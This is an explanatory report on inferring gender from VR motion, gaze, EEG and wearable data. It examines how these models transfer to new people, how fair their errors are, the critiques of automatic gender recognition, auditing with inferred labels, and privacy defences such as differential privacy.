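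Removing an important feature doesn't necessarily stop a model from inferring an attribute. Standing height was a top feature for gender in the ten-app study by Jarin and colleagues, but gender scores in some of the apps that obscure height rose from 70–80% to above 80% when the researchers added facial expressions to body motion. The sample was small, but the result suggests that another signal can make up for a missing bodily cue.

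### Testing the brain-wave result on patients with depression

A person-disjoint split shows how well a model works on new people in the same setting, but not whether it works on other kinds of people or in other settings.

Van Putten and colleagues found that beta waves helped to distinguish women from men among healthy adults. *Predicting Sex From EEG* (Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues, 2020) tested this on patients with major depression. Of the 144 patients recruited, 134 had usable recordings, and 93 of those were women. Each patient sat with closed eyes for ten minutes, once before and once after four weeks of treatment. Both times, beta waves made up a larger share of brain activity in women than in men at all 19 electrodes.

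The group difference therefore held up well, but it was less useful for classifying individuals. Using only the average share of beta waves, the model was right for 77% of patients before treatment and 70% afterwards. Always answering "woman" would have been right for 69%, only one patient fewer than the 94 the model classified correctly after treatment. In random samples with equal numbers of women and men, the model scored 69% and 72%, so the share of beta waves did contain some information about sex.

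These results are well below the 83% that Tveter and colleagues list for the same study. That figure appears to come from a model that used each electrode separately and was tested on the same patients it was fitted to. When the researchers left each patient out of the fitting in turn, the score fell to 67%. The simpler one-feature model was more accurate on new patients.

Unlike Bučková and colleagues, Jochmann and colleagues did not find that beta waves, or any other frequency band, stood out. Different recording conditions may explain this. The patients with depression all sat quietly with their eyes closed, while the hospital recordings were made in a mixture of situations, including flashing lights and mental tasks. Jochmann and colleagues suggest that differences in particular bands may be easier to see under uniform conditions.

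The broader finding, that a network can detect sex from an EEG, has transferred better to other people. Jochmann and colleagues combined 30 larger versions of their network, used the uncleaned recordings and reached 81% accuracy, the same as van Putten and colleagues. More than half of Jochmann's patients had epilepsy, headaches or a mood disorder, and more than half took drugs that affect the EEG. But they trained their network from scratch, so it is unclear whether the 2018 network would work in their hospital.

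### Borrowing another study's gaze features

Haria and colleagues trained new models on the six eye-movement features from Abdi Sargezeh and colleagues' study. The better model scored 55.0%, compared with 70% in the original study and 72.5% for Haria and colleagues' own two features.

The gap between 70% and 55% is weak evidence that the six features fail on new people, because with 45 people in each study it could easily be chance. The pictures had also changed from interiors to faces, the age range from 25–34 to 20–72, and the tracker from 1,000 measurements a second to 250. Any of these changes could have affected the result. Haria and colleagues also gave their own features an advantage by picking them for their performance on the larger dataset from which the 45 people apparently came.

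### From one virtual-reality app to another

*Cross-Domain Gender Identification Using VR Tracking Data*, by Qidi Wang, Alec Moore and colleagues, tested whether a model could identify gender when both the people and the activity changed. The paper appears in Virginia Tech's *CHCI Research Featured at ISMAR 2024* (2024), an overview of work at a conference on mixed and augmented reality. One dataset came from people assembling structures from pipes, and the other from people playing the game Half-Life: Alyx. No one was in both datasets, so the researchers could not test whether a model recognised the same person across them.

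Identifying gender across the two activities, a pipe-assembly task and a shooting game, was harder than within either one. Head position mattered, which fits the evidence on height. The researchers warn against the k-nearest neighbours algorithm, which gives a new recording the most common label among the training recordings most similar to it. One likely reason it failed is that the two activities don't closely resemble each other, so the nearest matches may have little to do with gender.

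Later work on identification suggests the same. The models in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications* (2025) recognised people accurately within one application but had only limited success across applications. This result may not hold for gender, because a model can recognise people by habits specific to one application, but it can infer gender partly from height, which is visible in any application where people stand.

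Even within familiar data, fairly simple changes can mislead a gender model. Kraiem and Davoust (2026), in *Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality*, altered recordings from public datasets in more than 100 ways. Small local noise had little effect, but coordinated changes to a person's overall style of movement, or to the consistency of the measurements, did much more damage. The researchers designed these changes as attacks, but a player who sits down or a headset that measures the floor height incorrectly might cause similar errors by accident.

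### Why transfer matters to companies and schools

Poor transfer makes a model less useful for surveillance. A company that trains a model on players of one game, whose gender it knows, can't simply apply it to strangers in another. Poor transfer is less of an obstacle to the company that runs an app, because it can ask some of its own users for their gender and train a model on their recordings.

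It also makes a teaching tool less reliable. The virtual-classroom researchers trained and tested their models on sixth-graders in a single lesson, so their scores estimate performance only for other sixth-graders taking that lesson. Some of the features would not exist in a lesson without classmates. A different teacher might also affect the results, since Coutrot and colleagues found that women's gaze depended partly on whether they were watching an actor or an actress. A useful test would apply the trained model, unchanged, to pupils at another school in a different lesson.

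### Cultures, ages and people outside the two labels

There is little evidence on other cultures. Jochmann and colleagues used records from one American hospital, Bučková and colleagues studied patients in the Czech Republic, and Jarin and colleagues' participants were all in one location. Haria and colleagues recorded a more varied group at a London museum, but they didn't report accuracy by nationality or test a model on nationalities missing from its training data. Both learned behaviour and bodily measurements could differ between cultures. For example, a height cut-off chosen in a tall population would label too many men as women in a shorter one.

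These studies also did not test whether a model trained on sixth-graders works on adults, or the reverse. The virtual classroom study included only sixth-graders, while Nair and colleagues, Haria and colleagues and Jochmann and colleagues studied only adults.

The gaze and EEG models in these studies also had only two categories, female and male. Jochmann and colleagues' network, for instance, gives every patient a score between 0 (female) and 1 (male). None of these studies reports how its model labels people who are neither.

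## Who is misclassified, and is the inference fair?

A model can be accurate overall and still make most of its errors on one group. Suppose a gaze model predicts the gender of 1,000 school pupils. Of these, 200 wear glasses, which can interfere with eye tracking.

| | Girls labelled correctly | Boys labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 380 of 400 | 380 of 400 | 95% |
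| With glasses | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 70% |
| All pupils | 430 of 500 | 470 of 500 | 90% |

The model is right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for girls with glasses, which is no better than guessing. These girls are a tenth of the pupils and account for half of the errors.

### Three definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's label, and $S$ is the model's probability for label 1, here "girl".

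- Equal error rates: among people with the same true label, the model is wrong equally often in every group, so $P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid Y=y, A=a)$ is the same for every $a$. The example fails this test, because the model mislabels 5% of girls without glasses and 50% of girls with them.
- Demographic parity: the model gives the label to the same share of every group, so $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the same for every $a$. The example fails again. The model labels 50% of the pupils without glasses "girl", but only 30% of those with glasses.
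- Calibration: a stated probability is correct in every group, so $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$. If the model attached a probability of 95% to every "girl" label, this would be correct for pupils without glasses. For pupils with glasses it would be too high, since only 50 of the 60 with that label (83%) are girls.

A perfect model would pass all three tests here, because half of each group are girls. The tests conflict when the predicted trait is more common in one group than in another. Suppose 40% of one group of students and 20% of another are depressed. A model finds 80% of the depressed students in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so its error rates are equal. But it flags 44% of the first group and 32% of the second, which violates demographic parity. Its flags are right 73% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so no single probability of depression would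 be correct for flagged students in both groups.

Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, rejected demographic parity when they tested models that detect depression, because depression levels in their data were higher among immigrants, non-male students and students whose parents had not been to college. Forcing the model to flag equal shares of each group would have meant missing more cases in one group or raising more false alarms in the other.

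Demographic parity between women and men makes no sense as a fairness test for a gender classifier, because it would require the classifier to label women and men "woman" at the same rate. Equal error rates are the more useful test.

### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known audit of gender classifiers, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Mr" and the photographs, so they recorded perceived gender.

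| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

*Gender Shades* calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value (precision), but the totals add up only if the figures are one minus recall. This means that Microsoft's software labelled about a fifth of the darker-skinned women "male".

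Poor photographs don't seem to explain the gap. The South African pictures were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types, yet Microsoft's software mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru do not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Skin colour may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) cites research suggesting that hairstyle, facial structure and clothing could matter more than skin type.

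Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had already released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on the same group, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism helped, although nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

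A large test by the US standards institute NIST in 2019 also found big differences between demographic groups, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. That test covered face recognition, which identifies people, so it is weak evidence about errors in guessing gender. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that the accuracy of three widely used gender classifiers still varied by race. The faces were computer-generated, so results for real people could differ.

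### Who do eye trackers and wearables fail?

There is less fairness research on behavioural data. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of sensing studies from 2018 to 2022. Only 5% of the studies examined harms to people with particular sensitive attributes, and 90% of those studies considered only gender and age.

In one direct comparison, from Al-Zaidawi's work on children reading, the gender model was about three percentage points less accurate for children with dyslexia. Most of the recent evidence on gaze concerns an earlier step, working out where somebody is looking. If a tracker often gets this wrong for one group, measurements of that group's fixations and saccades will be less reliable, and any guess based on them probably will be too.

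Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five models that estimate gaze direction from ordinary camera images. On the dataset used for training, the models' average errors ranged from 9.8 to 10.7 degrees for people labelled "Caucasian" and from 10.7 to 12.3 degrees for people labelled "Afro-American". All five models were less accurate for the "Afro-American" group, by 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. On another dataset, four of the five were less accurate for that group, by up to 4.4 degrees. The errors for men and women differed less.

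Only 7% of the training images showed people labelled "Afro-American", compared with 60% for "Caucasian". Akgül and colleagues tried three standard remedies that give smaller groups more weight in training, but none helped consistently. One explanation they offer is that using an image more often doesn't make the eyes in it any clearer if the lighting or contrast is poor.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the results in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. The significance tests treated every video frame as an independent case, although many frames came from the same person. The group labels were also predictions from FairFace, one of the paper's three classifiers, and a human annotator corrected obvious mistakes.

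Webcam eye tracking may work slightly less well for men. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026) tested a commercial tracker on 505 people and found an average on-screen error of 2.50 cm for men and 2.20 cm for women. Region and age made no reliable difference. Glasses made a larger difference than gender, with an average error of 2.90 cm for people who wore them and 2.36 cm for those who didn't. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that sells the tracker.

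If men's recordings are noisier, a gender classifier could learn to treat noise as a sign of being male. It would then tend to mislabel women as men when their recordings were noisy, for example because they wore glasses.

### The critique of automatic gender recognition

Some critics object to automatic gender recognition itself, so equal error rates would not satisfy them. Os Keyes, a researcher on technology and gender, made this objection in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), which examines research in the field, mostly on recognition from faces. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* summarises Keyes's results for 58 papers from 30 years of research. More than 90% treated gender as binary, and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Among papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

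The critics' main objections are that a system with two classes has no correct answer for a non-binary person, however much data its makers collect, and that even for women and men, it infers identity from the outside, although gender depends on how people understand themselves. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) argue in *Fairness through Feedback* that facial features are at best correlated with sex, so a system said to detect gender is detecting something else. The same objection applies at least as strongly to a pulse recording.

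The practical effects show up in error rates. Quaresmini and Zanotti reproduce results from a 2019 test in which Scheuerman and colleagues ran four commercial services on photographs sorted by hashtag.

| Hashtag | Average share labelled correctly | Range across the four services |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1–100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4–99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4–94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7–76.0% |

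The services mislabelled about 30% of the trans men, 12 times the error rate for the #man photographs. They could not label any non-binary person correctly.

These errors add to the misgendering that many trans people already face. In a survey that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of non-binary respondents said that people misgendered them every day, as did 25% of trans respondents who identified as women or men. Research has linked misgendering to depression and other harms.

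The consequences are more serious when a label controls access to something. Giggle, an app for women, used face software to screen new users. The software accepted Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, but a person at the company later reviewed her picture, classified her as a man and blocked her, and she sued. Her case shows that replacing software with human judgement is not a reliable remedy either.

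### Replies to the critique

One reply is that many studies don't claim to determine anyone's identity from the outside. The virtual-classroom researchers, for example, only asked whether gaze was related to the pupils' own answers, and no pupil was treated differently because of the result. This answers much of the second objection, at least while the work remains research, but not the first, since a model with two classes still leaves some people out.

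Medical research offers another reply, because the bodily trait may be what matters there. A network meant to detect a disease from brain waves might partly be detecting sex. One way to find out how much information about sex the recordings contain is to train a model to predict it from them. This seems a good reason to build such a model for testing, but it is a weaker reason to use one on patients, since their doctors can usually ask them or check their records. For a trans patient, a single predicted label could also leave out what a doctor needs to know, such as which hormones the patient takes.

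Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a system that shows people their predicted gender label and gives them five seconds to change it to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The person's answer is final, and silence counts as agreement. They would also forbid using the label to grant or refuse a service, which would remove most of the incentive to lie.

They acknowledge that if a person's own answer always overrides the inferred label, a system could just ask for it. For a form on a phone, asking seems simpler and better. The proposal also helps only people who see the label. Someone whose headset recording is classified weeks later has no chance to correct it.

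Some critics, including Hamidi and Scheuerman, want software to describe visible features, such as short hair, without naming a gender. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether such descriptions are neutral. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Participants associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others, so readers can still infer a gender from a description that doesn't name one.

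### Proxy discrimination

A model can also treat people differently by gender without ever receiving their gender, because other features encode it. This is called proxy discrimination.

In the virtual classroom, frequent head movement made the model more likely to predict "boy". Suppose a school used software that flagged pupils as inattentive when they moved their heads a lot. In an invented group of 100 girls and 100 boys, 20 girls and 20 boys are inattentive, and the software correctly flags 16 of each. It also flags 24 of the 80 attentive boys but only 12 of the 80 attentive girls, because the boys in this example move their heads more even when they are listening. An attentive boy is therefore twice as likely as an attentive girl to be wrongly flagged, although the software has no information about gender.

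Deleting the feature may not help if other features carry the same information. Giving the software the pupils' gender might work better, since it could then require more movement before flagging a boy. But it would then be applying different rules to girls and boys, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

Zhang and colleagues examined whether models that detect depression from students' behaviour make more errors for some groups than for others. The data came from about 500 students at one institution between 2018 and 2021. Phones and Fitbits recorded their sleep, steps, calls and phone use for ten weeks at a time, and a questionnaire measured depression. None of the eight models received demographic data, yet all of them had unequal error rates for at least some of the attributes tested: gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and whether the student was the first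 in the family to attend college.

The researchers then gave one of the better models the students' first-generation status. This removed the gap between first-generation and other students, but seemed to make the model less fair by gender and sexual orientation. An auditor who checked only first-generation status would have judged the change a success.

The study does not prove that the models used proxies, because unequal errors can also arise when a group is small or its sensors work less well. Six of the eight models also performed poorly, with balanced accuracy between 50% and about 61%, and the main results give the statistical significance of the gaps but not their size. A more direct test would check whether the features can predict gender, then remove that information and see whether the gap shrinks.

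A second model in the study predicted how engaged 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 felt in class, using measurements of conditions in the school and data from wristbands that recorded pulse, movement, skin temperature and sweating. The model did not use the pupils' gender as an input, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between its errors for girls and boys. But with 13 girls and 10 boys, they could have detected only a large difference.

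The same model predicted emotional engagement less accurately for pupils who felt too hot or too cold. Its average squared error was 0.63 for comfortable pupils, 0.74 for those who wanted to be warmer and 0.82 for those who wanted to be cooler. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model could be less accurate for poorer people, because they are less likely to have air conditioning. Its errors would then be linked to income, even though neither the model nor its makers had any income data.

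### Why auditors want inferred labels

The strongest fairness argument for inferring sensitive attributes is that nobody can compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each. Zhang and colleagues found the gaps only because the students had answered questions about themselves. Many organisations don't ask such questions, sometimes to protect privacy, so they cannot tell whether their software discriminates. Whether the law lets them process sensitive data for this purpose is a separate question.

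One common solution is to estimate race from a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in a certain neighbourhood. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the odds that someone with that surname and address is Black are

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 3 = 2$$

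or two to one, a probability of 67%. An auditor can use such probabilities to compare, say, the loan approvals of two groups without knowing anyone's race for certain.

First names can serve the same purpose for gender. ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, collects no demographic data, but it keeps pupils' names so that teachers know whose work they are marking. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to label the first names "male", "mostly male", "female", "mostly female", "androgynous" or "unknown".

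Researchers tested whether a model trained on an unrepresentative group would be less useful for everyone else. The model predicted how pupils would do on an assignment, and the researchers used its predictions to make the results of teaching experiments more precise. They trained it only on pupils labelled "male" or "mostly male", and the predictions were at least as helpful for the other pupils. They could not have run this check without inferred labels.

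The labels were also biased, because the program labels a name "unknown" if it isn't on its list. Sales and colleagues think this happens more often to immigrants, African Americans and members of other minorities. The "male" group was therefore disproportionately white and Asian, and a simple comparison of "male" and "female" pupils would leave out many of the children an auditor might worry about most.

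### How wrong labels distort a measured gap

Suppose a marking tool makes a mistake on 20% of girls' essays and 10% of boys', so the true gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor guesses gender from names and is right 90% of the time for each sex. With equal numbers of girls and boys, a tenth of the pupils labelled "girl" are boys, and a tenth of those labelled "boy" are girls. The measured error rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19% for pupils labelled "girl" and 11% for pupils labelled "boy", so the gap appears to be only 8 points.

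In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = (p_{\text{girl}} + p_{\text{boy}} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

where $p_{\text{girl}}$ and $p_{\text{boy}}$ are the shares of "girl" and "boy" labels that are correct.

| Share of labels that are correct | Measured gap when the true gap is 10 points |
|---|---|
| 98% | 9.6 points |
| 90% | 8 points |
| 70% | 4 points |
| 50% | 0 points |

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting 4 points instead of 10 takes about six times as many pupils.

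An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can reverse the calculation, dividing 8 by 0.8 to recover 10. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) tested the balance of face datasets with and without correcting for errors in the predicted labels, and some of the results differed.

The formula works only if errors in the labels are unrelated to errors in the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 girls have names missing from the list, and the marking tool makes mistakes on 12 of them and on 8 of the other 80. Its error rate is 20% for all girls but 10% for those labelled "girl", the same as for boys. The audit therefore measures a gap of zero, which remains zero when divided by a correction factor.

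A finding of a large difference can hold even if many of the labels are wrong. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used face software to label 8,100 computer-generated pictures of people at work, and the software labelled 76.4% of them "man". A reviewer checked only 50 pictures and agreed with the software on 48. But if half the pictures had really shown women, the software would have had to label more than half of those women "man", even if it made no mistakes about men. That error rate would be higher than the 34.7% that *Gender Shades* reported for IBM's software on darker-skinned women.

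### Asking people instead

Asking people to describe themselves avoids most of these errors and can include people whom two-class software leaves out. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compares the two approaches for computer-science academics. A name-based program was right for 98% of those who had described themselves as men or women, but wrong for all 15 who had described themselves as non-binary. An audit based on the program's labels could not detect discrimination against non-binary people, however large the sample.

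Software that infers gender from names also does worse on some kinds of data. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), which used names from a programmers' website, reports a recall of only 33% for female names. The software labelled many of the remaining female names "neither".

The main weakness of asking people is that not everyone answers, and those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to do so. The researchers studying computer scientists had survey answers on gender from 811 people but needed labels for 5,670. A sensible compromise is to ask a random sample and use the answers to measure how often the inferred labels are wrong for each group. The auditor can then correct the overall result, or abandon the labels if they are too inaccurate for some groups.

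The need for audits does little to justify inferring gender from gaze. At 70% accuracy, an audit using gaze labels would understate a real gap by three-fifths, while names or a short questionnaire would usually work much better. Pulse recordings could be as accurate as names, but an organisation with months of someone's pulse data can normally ask that person their gender.

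## What privacy is lost, and can the data be protected?

A headset wearer may agree to eye tracking because it makes the picture sharper or lets them select a button by looking at it. They probably don't expect anyone to use the same recording to guess their gender.

### Agreeing to a signal without knowing what it reveals

Many privacy laws rely on notice and consent, in which an organisation describes the data it collects and people decide whether to accept. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) argues that inference undermines this approach in two ways. Inferred data goes beyond what the notice described, so nobody agreed to it. Many laws also give sensitive data extra protection, but AI can derive it from combinations of ordinary data, which makes it nearly impossible to say which data is sensitive.

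His main example is the American retailer Target. According to a 2012 article by the journalist Charles Duhigg, Target used shopping records to find pregnant customers before they started buying baby products. The clues included unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Customers knew that the shop could see what they bought, but not that their purchases revealed a pregnancy.

Solove doubts that listing the possible inferences in a privacy notice would help much, since most people don't read privacy notices and can't judge the risks. Researchers also keep discovering new inferences, so a company can't list them all in advance. Few Beat Saber players, for instance, would have guessed that recordings of the game contain clues to their marital status.

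Solove calls the idea that people control what they share "a complete farce". That seems fair for pulse recordings, which reveal the wearer's sex almost every time. It is less clearly fair for gaze data, from which a model infers sex incorrectly about three times in ten. But people who agree to eye tracking usually don't know how accurately their data can reveal their sex.

### Do wrong and weak guesses matter?

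A wrong guess can cause harm even though it doesn't disclose a fact. If a shop wrongly labels a customer as pregnant and sends her advertisements for prams, her family may also think she is pregnant. She can't easily correct a label she doesn't know about.

A guess barely better than chance reveals very little about one person. If a model is right 55% of the time for each sex, the label "girl" raises the probability that a pupil is a girl from 50% to 55%. An advertiser with a million users might still profit from such labels, because choosing advertisements slightly better earns more on average. It would then treat its users according to labels that are wrong 45% of the time.

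Combining several weak guesses about the same person can produce a more accurate one. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if each guess is right 60% of the time and the errors are unrelated.

| Number of guesses | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Target's method probably worked in a similar way, since buying cotton balls reveals little by itself. Repeated recordings of the same signal add much less, because the same errors tend to recur, as they did with the Beat Saber players. A company that holds different kinds of data should guess more accurately, because a person whom a model misjudges from their gaze may still have a typical pulse or shopping list.

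### Who can see the data?

A headset's data passes to several recipients, each of which could run a model on it. The table draws on the review by Ibragimov and colleagues and on *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023).

| Who | What they can get | What limits misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the device | the original signals from every sensor | customers and regulators know whom to blame |
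| Developer of an app | whatever the device passes to apps | the device may withhold some signals |
| Operator of a multiplayer server | the motion data that it forwards | it may receive only head and hand motion |
| Other users | the movements of the person's avatar | their view may be short or partly blocked |
| Anyone with stored recordings | files from research datasets, app logs or leaderboards | the files may omit some signals or have fewer samples per second |

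People further down the table generally get poorer data, but they are harder to catch. Another player can film an avatar and recover its joint positions from the video. If a recording is public, it may be impossible to find out who downloaded it.

A defence protects data only from people who receive it after the defence is applied. If a headset's software adds noise to gaze data before passing it to an app, the app's developer gets noisy data, but the headset's maker can still use the original. Only measures that change what the sensors capture, such as covering the eye tracker or wearing shoes that alter one's walk, also protect against the maker. Ibragimov and colleagues found three papers on such measures among 50 on defences.

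Headsets also differ in how much gaze data they give to apps. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) report in *EyeSpy* that the Meta Quest Pro and Varjo XR-4 provide raw gaze data, while the Samsung Galaxy XR has separate permissions for coarse and fine data. The Apple Vision Pro reports only events, such as which item the user has selected, rather than continuous gaze data. Even when a headset withholds gaze data, gaze can leak through indirect channels.

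### What do people object to?

*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 124 people about sharing their eye-tracking data. More than 80% said they would share it to detect diseases such as Alzheimer's early, but most would not share it with a service that could infer their gender, race, sexual preference or identity. The participants were mostly young, highly educated and male, so other groups might answer differently.

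A much larger survey covered augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real world. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany. Each scenario described an assistant app that could determine one of 11 traits from the data it collected. The researchers varied who received the data, how long the app kept it and whether the app used it helpfully. Participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale.

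Respondents' average comfort rarely reached the neutral point. They were less comfortable with an app that inferred their sexual preference or identity than with one that inferred alertness or stress. For gender, answers in the United States were close to neutral, while those in Germany leaned towards uncomfortable. Women were more concerned than men about every trait.

People were less comfortable when friends, colleagues, the company's employees or the public could see the data than when the scenario mentioned no sharing. Sending the data to the app's cloud storage made no clear difference for any trait except sexual preference. So people seem to mind other humans seeing their data more than they mind computers processing it, although a computer in the cloud could make all the inferences they dislike.

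Participants were also more comfortable when the app benefited them. The researchers used product suggestions as their example of a benefit from inferring gender, but people in a preliminary survey tended to rate even those as slightly harmful.

Participants were reacting to imagined situations, and most had never owned augmented-reality glasses. Still, the survey helps explain why people in some earlier studies seemed fairly relaxed about eye tracking. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants didn't know what it could reveal.

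They recommend separate permissions for separate inferences, so that a user could allow an app to log them in by their gaze but not to infer their sexual preference. They also want companies to explain both that an inference is possible and how likely it is. This would be an improvement, but a permission alone can't stop an app that already has the raw data from running another model on it, so a technical defence is also needed.

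### Processing on the device

A headset can analyse gaze data on the device and send only the result to the app's developer. The developer never receives the raw recording, so can't use it to build new features or check the result.

How much privacy this protects depends on what data leaves the device. In the virtual classroom, a headset could send the teacher only each pupil's longest fixation on the screen, but that number was one of the most informative features for predicting gender. Steil and colleagues recommend sharing statistical summaries instead of raw gaze data, because an attacker can smooth away noise in a raw signal. Their advice makes sense as a defence against smoothing, but gender models usually use such summaries as input.

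Turning a recording into something people can't interpret doesn't necessarily protect privacy either. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) simulated a camera without a lens, which records the eye as an unrecognisable blur. They trained a model to identify 36 people, using 75 images of each, and tested it on 25 later images of each. Random guessing would identify 2.8% of the images correctly.

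| Data that the model received | Images identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image of the eye | 97.7% |
| Simulated image without a lens | 96.7% |
| Summary of 192 numbers from a neural network | 94.3% |
| The same summary compressed to 8 numbers | 93.2% |

The test was about identifying people and used images from a single sequence for each person. Six simple measures of brightness and the eye's position in the image were enough to reach 95.5%, so the model may have mostly recognised how the headset sat on each face. But the result fits the evidence from pulse recordings, whose embeddings also reveal the wearer's sex.

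Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each device trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. This keeps the recordings on the device, but it doesn't prevent the finished model from being used to infer sensitive attributes.

Encryption can hide even more in some cases. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (Ozdel, Nader and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for two parties to compare two people's gaze paths without showing each other the paths. The calculation runs on encrypted data and reveals only a similarity score. It requires extra computing and network traffic, and it assumes that both parties follow the agreed procedure. Someone who could compare a pupil's path with those of many known girls and boys might still learn from the scores which group it resembled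 more.

### Lowering the resolution

Another option is to make the data coarser. Vimalkanth and Mitra divided the field of view into 128 cells and released only the cell that contained the gaze. This cut identification from 72.6% to 38.1%, which is still about 14 times chance. The average error in gaze direction rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees.

The loss of accuracy looks small partly because the gaze estimates were already poor. Each cell was about 7.5 degrees high and 5.6 degrees wide, so a precise eye tracker would lose much more of its accuracy. Releasing only the cell also gives no protection if the app stores the rest of the measurement elsewhere. That remainder, the difference between the exact gaze direction and the centre of the cell, was enough to identify 62.1% of images.

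Coarse data may hide identity better than gender. Attention to the teacher was among the best clues to gender in the virtual classroom, and a coarse grid will still show that a pupil watches the teacher for a long time if the teacher and the screen fall in different cells.

Recording fewer samples per second has a similar limit. It makes the speed of saccades harder to measure, but Maynard and colleagues note that software can still reliably extract fixation features at low sampling rates. Saccades contributed less than fixations to the virtual-classroom model, so a lower rate might remove mainly the less useful information. It would also leave the wearer's height in the data.

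### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a released output can depend on one record. The output comes from a procedure $M$ that includes some randomness, usually added noise. The procedure is $\epsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A smaller $\epsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, changing one record can make any output at most 1.11 times as likely. At 1, it can make it 2.72 times as likely.

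The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the result. In the data of Steil and colleagues, fixation duration ranged from 0.11 to 2.75 seconds. Replacing one person's value could therefore change it by up to 2.64 seconds. With an $\epsilon$ of 1, the noise on a single person's value has a standard deviation of about 3.7 seconds, far longer than a typical fixation. For the average of 1,000 people, the sensitivity is a thousand times smaller and the noise is only 3.7 milliseconds.

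Differential privacy works well for statistics about large groups. A researcher could use it to publish the average fixation duration of 1,000 pupils without revealing much about any of them. But this doesn't prevent attribute inference, because anyone with a pupil's recording could compare it with published averages for girls and boys to guess the pupil's gender. To prevent that, researchers would have to add noise to the pupil's own recording, which distorts the data far more than adding noise to an average.

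### What epsilon allows an attacker to guess

Suppose the headset protects each pupil's whole record at $\epsilon$ before releasing it. Any output is then at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely to come from one possible record as from another, so it is also at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely to come from a girl as from a boy. If girls and boys are equally common, the odds after seeing the output are at most $e^{\epsilon}$ to 1 in favour of either. Even the best possible guess is therefore right no more often than

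$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

| Epsilon | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 15 | 99.99997% |

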